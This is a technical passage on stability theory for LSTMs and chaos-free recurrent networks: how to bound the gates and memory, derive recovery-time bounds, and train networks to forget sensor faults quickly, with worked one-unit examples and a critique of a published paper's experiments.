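The networks in the previous section multiply their state by the same weights at every step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) instead multiplies its memory by factors between 0 and 1, called gates, which it recomputes at each step from the current input and its state. Two runs with the same inputs but different states therefore have different gates and forget at different speeds. A proof has to bound the difference between the gates as well as the difference between the memories.

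### What the gates do

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step: the cell state c(t), which is its memory, and a vector h(t), which feeds the output and the next step's gates. Papers on LSTMs call h(t) alone the hidden state, but a disturbance can linger in either vector, so "the state" below means the pair. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped function whose values lie between 0 and 1, the equations are

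f = σ(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t) + b_f)

i = σ(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t) + b_i)

o = σ(W_o x(t) + U_o h(t) + b_o)

g = tanh(W_c x(t) + U_c h(t) + b_c)

c(t+1) = f ∘ c(t) + i ∘ g

h(t+1) = o ∘ tanh(c(t+1))

y(t) = U_y h(t) + b_y

where ∘ means multiplication entry by entry.

The forget gate f sets how much of each memory entry carries over to the next step. At f = 0.9, for example, the entry loses a tenth of its value. The candidate g is new content between −1 and 1, and the input gate i sets how much of it enters the memory. The memory then passes through a tanh, and the output gate o sets how much of the result appears in h.

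The cell state causes most of the difficulty because no tanh bounds it. If a forget gate stayed at exactly 1, the cell would accumulate everything the input gate let through and keep an old error permanently, much as Schiaparelli's software kept its wrong orientation. The sigmoid σ never reaches 1, but the weights and inputs determine how close it gets.

### Stability without a time limit

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2020), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, gave a sufficient condition for an LSTM to be input-to-state stable (ISS). This property concerns a single run:

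‖s(t)‖ ≤ β(‖s(0)‖, t) + γ(largest input up to time t),

where s is the pair (c, h), β fades to zero over time, and the bias b_c counts as part of the input. ISS means that small inputs eventually lead to small states. It compares the state with zero, not with the state of another run, so it does not imply that two runs with the same inputs ever meet.

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning model predictive control with long short-term memory networks*, added a condition for δISS, the property that does compare two runs. Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues extended it to several layers in 2023. Yoshihara and colleagues restate the ISS and δISS conditions as requirements on two-by-two matrices. For ISS, the matrix has a determinant of zero, so the requirement reduces to one line:

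σf + σi σo ‖U_c‖ < 1.

Here and below, σf, σi and σo are upper limits on the forget, input and output gates. The δISS matrix appears later in this section.

Yoshihara and colleagues object that this earlier work guarantees recovery without estimating how long it takes. The stated results do not give an estimate, but the δISS proof already contains a matrix whose powers bound the difference between two runs. Yoshihara and colleagues' starting case is the same as the 2021 condition, so that condition already implied a convergence rate. They added an explicit constant to go with the rate, a way of tightening both, and a definition of recovery time.

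They also considered finite-time stability, under which the difference reaches exactly zero after a finite number of steps. Researchers have proved it only under strict conditions and for a few kinds of network, such as Hopfield networks, but not for LSTMs.

### Bounding the gates and the memory

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) published this work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *Quantification and Control of LSTM Resilience Based on Stability Theory*. The 2025 version had the same four authors, but its title used "formulation and guarantee" instead of "quantification and control". This section describes the theorem from the 2025 version.

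The derivation begins with the largest value each gate can take. Suppose every input lies between −x_max and x_max, and every entry of h lies between −η and η. Since h is a gate times a tanh, η = 1 is always safe to begin with. For one unit's forget gate, the argument of σ is then at most

x_max × (sum of |W_f| along the unit's row) + η × (sum of |U_f| along the row) + the unit's bias.

Applying σ to the largest such value over all units, or to zero if that value is negative, gives σf. The same calculation gives σi and σo. For the candidate, the calculation uses the absolute value of the bias and replaces σ with tanh, which gives a limit φc on |g|.

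Replacing negative values with zero prevents any gate limit from falling below 0.5, even if a strongly negative bias keeps the gate nearly closed. This makes the bound looser than necessary, because the plain maximum over the units, negative or not, would also be valid.

The next step limits the memory. Each entry of the cell state satisfies

|c(t+1)| ≤ σf |c(t)| + σi φc.

In the worst case the cell keeps a share σf of its content and gains σi φc. These two effects balance at

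c_max = σi φc / (1 − σf).

If |c(t)| is at most c_max, the right-hand side is at most σf c_max + σi φc, which equals c_max again. The cell state therefore cannot leave this range. Nor can any entry of h exceed

h_max = σo tanh(c_max),

which is less than 1. Together the two limits describe an invariant set, shaped like a box.

Terzi and colleagues used this box. Yoshihara and colleagues noticed that the calculation started from η = 1 but gave a smaller limit on h, h_max. Replacing η with h_max lowers all the gate limits, which lowers c_max, which lowers h_max again. They write k for the number of refinements, so k = 0 is the earlier result. They prove by induction that every box is invariant and lies inside the one before, so an engineer can stop at any k and still have a valid bound.

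### From a two-by-two matrix to a time

Now take two runs with the same inputs, and let Δc and Δh be the lengths of the differences between their c and h vectors. The difference in retained memory splits into two parts:

f₁ ∘ c₁ − f₂ ∘ c₂ = f₁ ∘ (c₁ − c₂) + (f₁ − f₂) ∘ c₂.

The first part is at most σf Δc. In the second part, the gates differ only because the two h vectors differ. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so this part is at most ¼‖U_f‖ c_max Δh. Treating i ∘ g in the same way and adding everything up gives

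Δc(t+1) ≤ σf Δc(t) + α Δh(t), with α = ¼‖U_f‖ c_max + σi‖U_c‖ + ¼‖U_i‖ φc.

For h, the output gate passes on at most σo times the new difference in c, and the difference between the two output gates adds at most q Δh(t), with q = ¼‖U_o‖ tanh(c_max). So

Δh(t+1) ≤ σo σf Δc(t) + (σo α + q) Δh(t).

The coefficients form the comparison matrix A, with rows

(σf, α)

(σo σf, σo α + q).

A is two by two regardless of the number of units in the LSTM layer, because it bounds the sizes of the two differences and not their individual entries. Aᵗ bounds both differences after t steps. If ρ(A) is below 1, the network is δISS. This test is safe, unlike one based on the spectral radius of a weight matrix, because A has no negative entries and so cancellation cannot lower ρ(A). Yoshihara and colleagues also prove that ρ(A) never increases from one refinement to the next.

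A time limit also requires a constant. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ be the eigenvalues of A, let r = λ₂/λ₁, and let ν be the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of A. Then ‖Aᵗ‖ is at most μ(t) ρ(A)ᵗ, where

μ(t) = √(1 + r²ᵗ + (ν/λ₁)² ((1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r))²).

This factor plays the part of the overshoot K in the general contraction formula. For a layer with n units, two states inside the box are at most 2√n √(c_max² + h_max²) apart. The theorem for a single layer then reads:

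The recovery time is at most the smallest T such that, for every t ≥ T,

μ(t) ρ(A)ᵗ · 2√n √(c_max² + h_max²) ≤ e / ‖U_y‖.

The condition must hold for every later step because μ(t) can rise at first, so the left-hand side need not fall steadily.

The theorem assumes that the network starts inside the k-th box and that ρ(A) is below 1 for that k. As in the first section, it also assumes that normal and disturbed inputs both stay within the permitted range and are the same from step t₀ onwards. The formula does not depend on the details of the disturbance, because the box contains every state that a permitted disturbance could produce.

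The starting assumption becomes stricter as k grows, since the boxes shrink. Yoshihara and colleagues don't see this as a practical limitation, because engineers usually start LSTMs from a state of zero, which lies in every box. But a memory fault, such as a flipped bit in a stored cell value, could put c far outside the box, and then the theorem no longer applies. Software can guard against this by clipping the stored state to the box at each step, which changes nothing in normal operation.

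### A one-unit LSTM

An LSTM with one input and one unit is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, all four input weights are 0.5, all four recurrent weights are 0.3, all biases are zero, and inputs range from −1 to 1. These values are illustrative and do not come from a trained controller.

With η = 1, the argument of every gate is at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. So all three gate limits are σ(0.8) = 0.690, and the candidate limit is tanh(0.8) = 0.664. The memory limit is

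c_max = 0.690 × 0.664 / 0.310 = 1.478,

and h_max is 0.690 × tanh(1.478) = 0.622. The comparison matrix has rows (0.690, 0.368) and (0.476, 0.321), with a spectral radius of 0.963.

The first refinement replaces 1 with 0.622. The largest gate argument falls to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.622 = 0.687, which lowers the gate limits to 0.665 and the candidate limit to 0.596. The spectral radius falls to 0.903. The last column of the table gives the full bound for an output equal to h and a tolerance of 0.01.

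| Refinements k | c_max | h_max | ρ(A) | Steps for ρ(A)ᵗ to fall a thousandfold | Full bound (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.478 | 0.622 | 0.963 | about 182 | 153 |
| 1 | 1.184 | 0.551 | 0.903 | about 68 | 55 |
| 2 | 1.132 | 0.536 | 0.892 | about 60 | 49 |
| Limit | 1.118 | 0.532 | 0.889 | about 59 | 47 |

A drop of 0.06 in the spectral radius cuts the time by almost two thirds, and the first refinement accounts for most of the reduction. At 10 milliseconds per step, the full bound falls from 1.53 seconds to 0.55 seconds after one refinement and to 0.47 seconds in the limit.

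Yoshihara and colleagues could not find a formula for the limit, so they give a faster way of approaching it. They replace each curve with a straight line above it and solve the simpler problem. The result always overestimates the limit, so it is safe to use. In this example, one such step lowers h_max from 0.622 to 0.534, while an ordinary refinement lowers it only to 0.551.

The final box cannot shrink any further in this example, because a constant input of 1 brings the cell state to 1.118 and h to 0.532, the limits in the last row. The remaining slack comes from the comparison matrix. In a simulation with this input and starting states at opposite corners of the final box, the outputs agree to within 0.01 after 13 steps, while the bound is 47 steps. The simulation covers only one input sequence, so the true worst case may be longer.

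Part of the gap arises because the matrix combines worst cases that cannot occur together. The proof bounds the effect of the cell state on h by taking the slope of tanh as 1, which is right only when the cell state is near zero. It bounds the effect of the output gate by taking tanh at its largest value, which requires the cell state to be at its limit. At a cell state of 1.118, the slope of tanh is only 0.35. The lower-left entry of the matrix is 0.434, but the real network's corresponding slope at that cell state is about 0.15.

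### Forget gates close to 1

The requirement ρ(A) < 1 can be written without eigenvalues. The determinant of A is σf q, because the terms containing α cancel, and a little algebra then shows that ρ(A) is below 1 exactly when

σo α < (1 − σf)(1 − q).

As σf approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. The left-hand side grows, because α contains c_max, which has 1 − σf in its denominator. When the forget gate can stay nearly open, the memory can grow large, and a small difference between the two runs' forget gates, multiplied by that memory, makes a large difference to what each run retains.

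In the one-unit example, the bound grows quickly as only the forget gate's bias increases. The values in the table are for the limit of the refinements.

| Forget-gate bias | σf | ρ(A) | Bound for e = 0.01 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.659 | 0.889 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 0.716 | 0.962 | 148 |
| 0.35 | 0.737 | 0.990 | about 580 |
| 0.5 | 0.766 | 1.031 | none |
| 1 | 0.845 | 1.160 | none |

The bound disappears while the forget gate is still well below 1. But the network with a bias of 1 may still forget its starting state. Under a constant input of 1, for instance, small differences around its resting state shrink by about 15% per step. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so when the spectral radius is above 1, this proof fails but the network may still be safe.

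A forget-gate limit of 0.99 allows only very small recurrent weights. If the other three recurrent weights in the example are set to zero, the forget gate's recurrent weight must be below about 0.0022 to satisfy the inequality. Even if that weight is also zero, memory differences can shrink by as little as 1% per step, and at that rate a thousandfold reduction takes 688 steps. An LSTM that must retain information for several hundred steps therefore cannot also have a short guaranteed recovery time, at least for inputs that hold its forget gate open.

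Widening the input range has a similar effect. If the original example must accept inputs from −2 to 2, the spectral radius is 1.20 even in the limit of the refinements, so no bound exists. An LSTM may therefore have a bound only if the sensor readings are clipped to a narrow range, whereas the bound for the one-unit tanh network in the first section was the same for every input range.

The number of units affects the bound through more than the factor √n, because the gate limits depend on row sums and a longer row usually has a larger sum. With 16 units and recurrent weights of size 0.1, the absolute values in a row of U_f add up to 1.6. If the inputs contribute another 0.5, the first limit on the forget gate is σ(2.1) = 0.89. This limit assumes that all 16 entries of h are at their extremes with the most unfavourable signs, which may never happen in operation.

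### What further layers add

In an LSTM with several layers, the h vector of one layer is the input to the next. Each layer has its own comparison matrix, and the theorem requires every matrix to have a spectral radius below 1. Inputs to the deeper layers always lie between −1 and 1, so Yoshihara and colleagues set x_max to 1 for those layers. Using the first layer's refined h_max instead would give tighter limits.

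A second layer does more than repeat the first layer's delay. While the first layer is still recovering, it keeps sending slightly wrong inputs to the second, and each of these starts a new disturbance that must fade in turn. For two layers, the bound on the difference in the top layer's state is

μ₂(t) ρ₂ᵗ D₂ + (t + 1) μ₁(t) μ₂(t) a₂ max(ρ₁, ρ₂)ᵗ D₁,

where the subscripts number the layers, D is the largest initial difference in a layer's state, and a₂ measures how strongly the second layer's state responds to its input in a single step. The factor t + 1 counts the steps at which the first layer's error can enter the second. With three layers, the contribution of the bottom layer carries the factor (t + 1)(t + 2)/2, and so on. The exponential eventually outweighs all such factors, but they delay convergence.

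Adding an identical second layer to the one-unit example raises its bound from 47 steps to 82. If one layer is much slower than the other, the slower layer's rate dominates, because the formula uses the larger of the two spectral radii.

### Chaos-free networks

An alternative is to choose a gated network whose structure makes the proof easier. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a design that Laurent and von Brecht introduced in 2017. LSTMs can behave chaotically, with small differences in state growing into large ones. Laurent and von Brecht designed their network so that without input it always settles to rest. Its state is a single vector h, with

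h(t+1) = f ∘ tanh(h(t)) + i ∘ tanh(W x(t) + b),

where the gates f and i depend on the input and on h, as in an LSTM. The candidate depends only on the input. There is no separate cell state, and the memory passes through tanh at every step. Each of the two terms is therefore always less than 1 in size, and no entry of h can leave the range from −2 to 2.

De Carli and colleagues prove that this network is ISS for any choice of weights. The forget gate is at most σf, which is below 1, and tanh never increases the size of a number, so the size of the first term is at most σf times that of the old state. The size of the second term depends only on the input and the bias. Applying this bound at every step shows that the size of the state is at most a fading term σfᵗ‖h(0)‖ plus a term proportional to the largest input, which is the ISS property.

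For δISS, the differences between the gates count as well. Using the maximum norm, De Carli and colleagues find that the difference between two runs shrinks in each step by at least the factor

ρ = σf + ¼‖R_f‖ + ¼‖R_i‖ φc,

provided that ρ is below 1. Here R_f and R_i are the weights from the state to the two gates, and φc is again the limit on the candidate. They trained several of these networks without enforcing the condition, and the resulting networks consistently violated it.

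The condition is only sufficient, so violating it does not by itself show that a network fails to forget. A one-unit example does show that failure is possible:

h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t)) + σ(10h(t) − 5) tanh(2x(t)).

With zero input, the second term vanishes and every run settles to zero, as the network's design guarantees. With a constant input of 1, a run that starts at 0 settles near 0.015, while a run that starts at 1 settles near 1.41. The input gate is almost closed in the first run and almost fully open in the second, and each state holds the gate in that position. ISS allows both outcomes because both states remain within a limit set by the input. In a controller that behaved this way, a burst of bad readings could permanently change the motor commands.

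When the condition holds, it gives a time limit. Two states differ by at most 4 in any entry, so for an output equal to h and a tolerance e, the bound is ln(4/e)/ln(1/ρ) steps, rounded up. De Carli and colleagues allow layer inputs of up to 2 because deeper layers receive states of that size. The same argument works for a single layer with inputs up to 1, using that smaller limit. With input weights of 0.5, recurrent weights of 0.3 and zero biases, as in the LSTM example, ρ is 0.860 and the bound is 40 steps for a tolerance of 0.01.

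This is close to the refined LSTM bound of 47 steps, but the two behave differently as the forget gate opens. In the LSTM, the difference between two forget gates multiplies a memory that can be as large as c_max, whereas in the chaos-free network it multiplies tanh(h), which never exceeds 1. So the factor 1/(1 − σf) does not appear in ρ, and the recurrent weights can be much larger at the same forget-gate limit.

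De Carli and colleagues then remove the connections from the state to the gates. In the resulting decoupled-gate network, R_f and R_i are zero, so ρ equals σf. Since σf is always below 1, the network is δISS whatever weights training produces. A single layer loses some flexibility because its gates can no longer respond to its own state. In a multilayer network, the gates of deeper layers still respond to the states of the layers before them, and De Carli and colleagues argue that this restores much of the lost flexibility. As with LSTMs, each added layer introduces factors that grow with t and delay convergence.

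Being δISS by design does not guarantee that a decoupled-gate network forgets its starting state quickly. With the example's input weight of 0.5, σf is 0.622 and the bound is 13 steps. If training raises the weights and bias until the forget gate's argument can reach 8, σf is about 0.9997 and the bound is about 17,900 steps, or three minutes at 10 milliseconds per step. A designer who needs a particular recovery time still has to limit the forget gate's weights and bias, which is easy to do during training because the rate in this network depends only on them.

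## Experiments on how tight the bounds are and what they cost

A recovery-time bound helps an engineer only if it is fairly close to the true worst case and a network that satisfies it can still perform its task. Yoshihara and colleagues ran an experiment on each condition. The first compared the bound with measured recovery times in very small random LSTMs. In the second, they trained larger LSTMs to recover quickly and measured how much accuracy the networks lost.

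### Twenty random networks

For the first experiment, Yoshihara and colleagues generated 20 LSTMs with one input, one unit and one output. They drew the input weights at random between 0 and 0.1, and the recurrent and output weights between 0 and 1. Each network received a constant input of 0.5 for 100 steps. In a second run, the input rose to 1.0 for one step, and they counted the steps until the outputs of the two runs agreed again. They then computed each network's bound with 0 to 20 refinements of the invariant box.

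Twenty refinements cut the spectral radius of the comparison matrix by 32% on average. Some networks had no finite bound at first, but after 20 refinements all of them met the condition for having one. The bounds also moved closer to the measured times, and the improvement levelled off by about the twentieth refinement.

The paper does not give the tolerance, so readers cannot recompute these times exactly. One can still work through a typical network by setting every weight to the middle of its range, which is 0.05 for the input weights and 0.5 for the others. With zero biases and inputs from −1 to 1 (the paper specifies neither), the spectral radius falls from 0.974 without refinement to 0.662 in the limit, which is also a drop of 32%. With a tolerance of 0.001, the times for this network are as follows.

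| Calculation or simulation | Steps |
|---|---|
| Bound without refinement | 264 |
| Bound after one refinement | 25 |
| Bound in the limit of the refinements | 11 |
| Simulated recovery from opposite corners of the final box, with constant input 1 | 9 |
| Simulated recovery from the experiment's pulse | 3 |

The refined bound is at most 2 steps too long, since the true worst case is at least 9 steps. The bound is almost four times as long as the time given by the pulse because the pulse is mild. With an input weight of 0.05, the pulse changes the output by only 0.0035, whereas the bound covers every pair of states in the box.

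For a disturbance of known size, the same proof gives a sharper answer. When the inputs of the two runs differ by Δx, the inequality for the state differences gains a second term:

(Δc(t+1), Δh(t+1)) ≤ A (Δc(t), Δh(t)) + a Δx(t)

The vector a has the entries

a₁ = ¼‖W_f‖ c_max + σi‖W_c‖ + ¼‖W_i‖ φc

a₂ = σo a₁ + ¼‖W_o‖ tanh(c_max).

In the typical network, a single step with Δx = 0.5 can change the output by at most 0.0038, and the difference then falls below 0.001 within 4 steps. In the simulation, the change was 0.0035 and the difference took 3 steps to fall below 0.001. An engineer who can limit the size and length of a sensor fault can therefore prove a much shorter recovery time than the general theorem gives.

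### Infinite bounds counted as 100

Before computing average errors and correlations, Yoshihara and colleagues replaced every infinite bound with 100, the length of the test, explaining that infinite values would have made the statistics meaningless. Their listed algorithm also returns infinity for finite bounds longer than 100 steps, so those bounds became 100 as well. The typical network above has an unrefined bound of 264 steps, which would enter the statistics as 100. With a looser tolerance of 0.01, its unrefined bound would still be 176 steps, and the pulse would be too small to need any recovery.

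To illustrate the replacement, suppose five networks recover in 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps and have bounds of 20, 30, 25, infinity and infinity.

| Treatment of the infinite bounds | Correlation with measured times | Mean error (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave those networks out | 0.50 | 19 |
| Enter 100 | 0.88 | 47 |
| Enter 1,000 | 0.87 | 407 |

The mean error depends mostly on the number substituted for an infinite bound, and the correlation depends mostly on which networks have no finite bound. Here those are the two networks that recover most slowly, which makes the bounds look like good predictors of recovery time. If they were the two fastest, the correlation would be negative.

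The replacement makes the error at low numbers of refinements look smaller than it was. It may also explain why the correlation dipped temporarily as the refinements increased, because networks stopped being counted as 100 one by one. The fall in the spectral radius and the finding that all 20 networks eventually met the condition do not depend on the replacement, so they are better evidence for the refinement than the reported correlation and error.

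### Training a network to forget

The second experiment used a simulated system of two water tanks. A pump fills the first tank, which drains into the second, and the second drains away. At each step, a 22-unit LSTM received the pump setting and noisy readings of both water levels, and predicted the levels one step later. The LSTM was therefore a model of the plant, the kind that model predictive control (MPC) uses to plan actions, and did not control the pump itself.

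Yoshihara and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = mean absolute error + max(ρ(A) − 1 + ε, 0).

The mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction error. The control parameter ε, which is separate from the tolerance e, sets a target of 1 − ε for the spectral radius ρ(A). The penalty is zero when ρ(A) is at or below the target, and above it the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. At ε = 0.1 the target is 0.9, and powers of 0.9 take 66 steps to fall a thousandfold. At ε = 0.5 the target is 0.5, and powers of 0.5 take 10 steps.

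The permitted range for ε ends at 0.5, probably because a stricter target would be impossible to reach. The forget-gate limit given by the formula is never below 0.5, and ρ(A) cannot be smaller than that limit. Even a spectral radius of exactly 0.5 would require the recurrent weights of the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate all to be zero, so the LSTM's state could no longer affect what it keeps or writes.

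A penalty does not guarantee that training will reach the target, so an engineer still has to compute ρ(A) for the finished network. Miller and Hardt had earlier developed a stricter method for LSTMs. They derived a stability condition and a projection that moves the weights back into the set that satisfies the condition. Applying the projection during training ensures that the network meets the condition.

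Yoshihara and colleagues trained networks with nine values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5. As ε increased, prediction error tended to rise and measured recovery time tended to fall. Refining the box shortened the bounds much less than in the first experiment. This may be because refinement acts only through the recurrent weights, which the penalty had probably already made small. They report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results between neighbouring values of ε is due to chance.

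A further test with ε = 0.05 gives the clearest figures for the loss of accuracy. The penalised network had a mean absolute error of 0.010, compared with 0.007 for a baseline trained without the penalty. Both errors are small relative to the range of water levels, which is 0 to 10, but the levels usually change very little in one time step of 0.01 time units. Simply predicting that the next level will equal the latest reading would therefore give a mean absolute error of about 0.008, which is the mean absolute size of the noise in the test readings (standard deviation 0.01).

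By this standard, the baseline is slightly better than repeating the latest reading, and the penalised network is slightly worse. Averaging out noise requires some memory of earlier readings, so one would expect forced forgetting to cause a loss of this kind. The result also shows that a network with little memory can easily predict one step ahead in this system. It gives little information about how much accuracy is lost in tasks where old readings matter.

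Yoshihara and colleagues also warn that their method can be counterproductive for an unstable system. Two copies of an unstable plant drift apart even if they start in almost the same state and receive the same commands. A network that must forget its starting state cannot reproduce this divergence from its own memory, so a strong penalty could make it a poor model of the plant.

### Training on false readings instead

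A more direct way to prepare a network for sensor faults is to include them in its training data. Yoshihara and colleagues added random pulses to the water-level readings, each lasting 10 steps, at an average rate of one per 1,000 steps. They trained three networks with different maximum pulse sizes, which are 1, 3 and 10 in the description of the training but 1, 5 and 10 in the table of results. They tested every network with a burst of readings too high by 1, 5 or 9.

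| Measure | Baseline | Pulses up to 1 | Pulses up to 5 | Pulses up to 10 | Penalty, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Recovery time, burst of 1 | 21.31 | 17.04 | 9.31 | 4.49 | 0.86 |
| Recovery time, burst of 5 | 22.91 | 19.74 | 8.11 | 4.74 | 1.04 |
| Recovery time, burst of 9 | 24.39 | 17.33 | 8.11 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Peak deviation, burst of 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
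| Peak deviation, burst of 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.83 | 3.05 | 1.30 |
| Peak deviation, burst of 9 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 3.30 | 5.88 | 2.80 |
| Spectral radius ρ(A) | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 6.0 × 10⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 0.9476 |
| Recovery-time bound | none | none | none | none | 19.32 |

The penalised network recovered more than 20 times as fast as the baseline and did better on every measure than the network trained with the largest pulses. Training on pulses sped up recovery, but none of the three networks came close to having a finite bound.

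The enormous spectral radii come from the term 1/(1 − σf) in the limit on the memory and do not mean that those networks behaved wildly. All four networks without a bound recovered in the tests. The forget gate of a 22-unit network with three inputs has 25 weights per unit. If these average 1 in size and all the signals are at their extremes, the argument of the gate can reach 25, which makes 1/(1 − σf) about 7 × 10¹⁰. The calculation has to allow for this combination even if it never occurs.

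The penalised network did worse than the baseline on peak deviation, the largest difference between its outputs with and without the burst. Its peak was seven times the baseline's for the smallest burst and more than twice the baseline's for the largest. A simple running average shows why faster recovery can bring a larger peak:

h(t+1) = w h(t) + (1 − w) x(t).

Suppose 11 readings in a row are too high by 1. At w = 0.99, each reading has little weight, so the average rises by only 0.10, but it takes 234 steps to come back to within 0.01. At w = 0.9, the average rises by 0.69 and takes 41 steps to come back to within 0.01. The faster average gives more weight to recent readings, whether they are right or wrong.

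Which behaviour is better depends on the plant. If an alarm shuts off the pump whenever the predicted level is wrong by 2, the largest burst would trigger the alarm with the penalised network but not with the baseline. If a small error is harmless for one time unit but damaging over twenty, the penalised network is better. Yoshihara and colleagues conclude that their approach ensures resilience better than data-driven methods under any noise conditions. That conclusion is too strong given the peak deviations in their own table, and they tested only one kind of burst on one system.

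They suggest that deriving the γ term of δISS explicitly could also help limit the peak. For a single layer, their proof already provides a way to limit the deviation at every step, by starting from two equal states and applying the inequality with the vector a once for each step of the burst. A future training penalty could include this limit alongside the spectral radius.

### Unresolved problems with the reported bound

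The bound of 19.32 is about 19 to 22 times the measured times of 0.86 to 1.04. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how loose the theorem's bound is, because the reported numbers are inconsistent with each other.

The table does not give units for its times. They are not whole numbers, so they are probably in simulated time, at 0.01 time units per step. The length of the test supports this reading. The record lasted 35 time units and the burst ended at about 10.1, so the longest recovery that could appear is about 24.9, and the longest in the table is 24.39. (The baseline's recovery from the largest burst therefore rests on only half a time unit of further data.)

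If the bound has the same unit, 19.32 means 1,932 steps. With a spectral radius of 0.9476, the factor ρ(A)ᵗ has fallen to about 10⁻⁴⁵ by then, so the other factors in the theorem would have to be enormous for the bound to last that long. Reading 19.32 as a number of steps does not work either, because ρ(A)ᵗ would still be 0.35, and 35% of the difference between two possible water levels would be far outside the tolerance. The tolerance cannot be much above 0.03, since the baseline needed more than 21 time units to recover from a peak deviation of 0.03.

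One possible explanation is that the spectral radius and the bound were computed with different numbers of refinements, since the table does not state how many were used for each. If the spectral radius without refinement were about 0.995, for example, a bound of 1,932 steps would be plausible. But such a large effect would be surprising, because refinement made little difference elsewhere in the two-tank experiment.

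The preprint's formulas also differ from one another in ways that affect the bound:

- The theorem starts from a largest state difference of 2√n √(c_max² + h_max²) for n units. The index that Yoshihara and colleagues propose for practical use has 2 in place of 2√n. With 22 units and a spectral radius of 0.9476, this makes the result about 29 steps too short.
- The listed algorithm includes the factor 2√n, but compares the result with e instead of e/‖U_y‖. If the norm of the output weights is 5, this makes the result about 30 steps too short. If the norm is below 1, the result is too long, which is safe.
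- The tolerance needs converting because the network works with water levels rescaled from the range 0 to 10 to the range −1 to 1. The paper divides e by 10, but the correct divisor is 5. This error is on the safe side and adds about 13 steps.

The missing √n makes no difference in the first experiment, where n is 1. Omitting the output norm only lengthens the bounds there, because the output weights are at most 1. In a 22-unit network the first two differences matter, because an index shorter than the theorem's bound is not a proven limit. None of the three differences is nearly large enough to explain the 1,932 steps.

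In a rough calculation, if the theorem's other factors, including the division by the tolerance, multiply to between 10⁴ and 10⁶, a spectral radius of 0.9476 gives a bound of 172 to 257 steps. This is 1.7 to 2.6 time units, or about twice the longest measured recovery of the penalised network. The true ratio could therefore be near 2 or near 20. An engineer would need the tolerance, the unit of time, the number of refinements and the exact formula used for the table before quoting a ratio. The first place to check is the 2026 journal version by Yoshihara and colleagues.

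### Fast forgetting limits memory

A bound on recovery time also limits useful memory. If the theorem guarantees convergence to within e after T steps from any starting states, then two input histories that agree over the last T steps produce current outputs that differ by at most e, even if the histories differed before that. The network therefore cannot perform a task that requires its output to change by more than e in response to something that happened more than T steps ago, however long it trains.

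Delayed recall is a simple task of this kind. The network receives a cue of +1 or −1, then zeros for many steps, and must then identify which cue it received.

In the one-unit tanh network from the first section, with w = 0.9, the cue leaves the state at 0.76 or −0.76. After about 44 more steps, the two possible states differ by only 0.01. A large output weight could magnify the difference, but it would also magnify errors. A constant error of 0.0005 in the input can shift the state by 0.005, which is enough to hide the cue.

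With w = 1.5, the network has the two resting states described earlier, so it can store the cue indefinitely. But a single false reading of −2 is enough to move it from the positive state to the negative one, and for the same reason it will not return by itself.

In their comparison of stable and unconstrained recurrent networks, Miller and Hardt argue that stable networks cannot have long-term memory. So if a stable and an unconstrained network perform equally well on a task, either the task does not need long-term memory or the unconstrained network does not have it either. Their comparison predates the LSTM time bound, and equal performance on their tasks does not show that stable networks would match unconstrained ones on other tasks.

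How much forgetting harms a controller's performance depends on whether the plant keeps supplying the forgotten information. If the quadrotor controller in the first section forgot its estimate of the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio, it could probably form a new one from the next few readings. A controller that must remember an event the sensors no longer show, such as a part that came loose a minute ago, cannot recover that information from later readings. Yoshihara and colleagues expect both the loss of accuracy and the error in the bound to grow as tasks depend more on long-term memory, and they suggest looking for less restrictive δISS conditions.

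One practical answer is to keep long-term information outside the recurrent network. For example, a separate program could store a fault flag and pass it to the network as an input at every step. The network could then forget quickly without losing the flag. The proof would still cover the network but not the correctness of the flag, so the program would need its own checks and a way to clear old values.

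### What sampled tests can show

Tests are still necessary for networks without a finite bound, and they show how quickly a network recovers in ordinary use. Grande, Harris and colleagues (2021) assessed stability from data in *Data-driven stability assessment of multilayer long short-term memory networks*. They noted that machine-learning methods can perform as well as advanced control methods but lack the properties of traditional stability theory.

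A slow recovery in a test shows that the worst-case recovery time is at least that long, but fast recoveries support only a statement about probability. Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 disturbances independently at random, and the network recovers from all of them within a set time limit. The engineer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of disturbances drawn in the same way would cause a recovery slower than the limit. This result does not cover disturbances from another source, such as a new kind of sensor fault, or a rare input chosen to cause trouble.

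Deliberately difficult tests are more informative about the worst case than random ones. In the typical one-unit LSTM above, starting from opposite corners of the box gave 9 steps and the proof gave 11, so the worst case is between 9 and 11 steps. This approach is harder in larger networks because the number of corners grows quickly. The state of a 22-unit LSTM has 44 numbers, so its box has 2⁴⁴ corners, or about 18 trillion, and the inputs can vary too. A computer can search for bad combinations by repeatedly adjusting the starting states and inputs to slow recovery, but it may miss the worst one.

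Testers can also disturb the hidden state directly, for instance by holding it at zero for 100 steps and then letting the network run normally. This imitates a controller that temporarily loses its memory. For the one-unit tanh network with w = 0.9 and a constant input of 1, the state returns to within 0.01 of its normal value in 3 steps. If the input is zero, the normal state is already zero and the test changes nothing. A fast recovery therefore shows only that the network recovers quickly from one starting state under the inputs that followed.

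For the network alone, holding the state at zero for one step or for 100 has the same effect, because the state is zero at release either way and only later inputs affect what follows. The length of the interruption matters when the network controls a plant, because the plant moves under the altered commands and later sends back different readings. A test with the plant attached therefore measures the recovery of the whole system, including any way the plant helps or hinders it.

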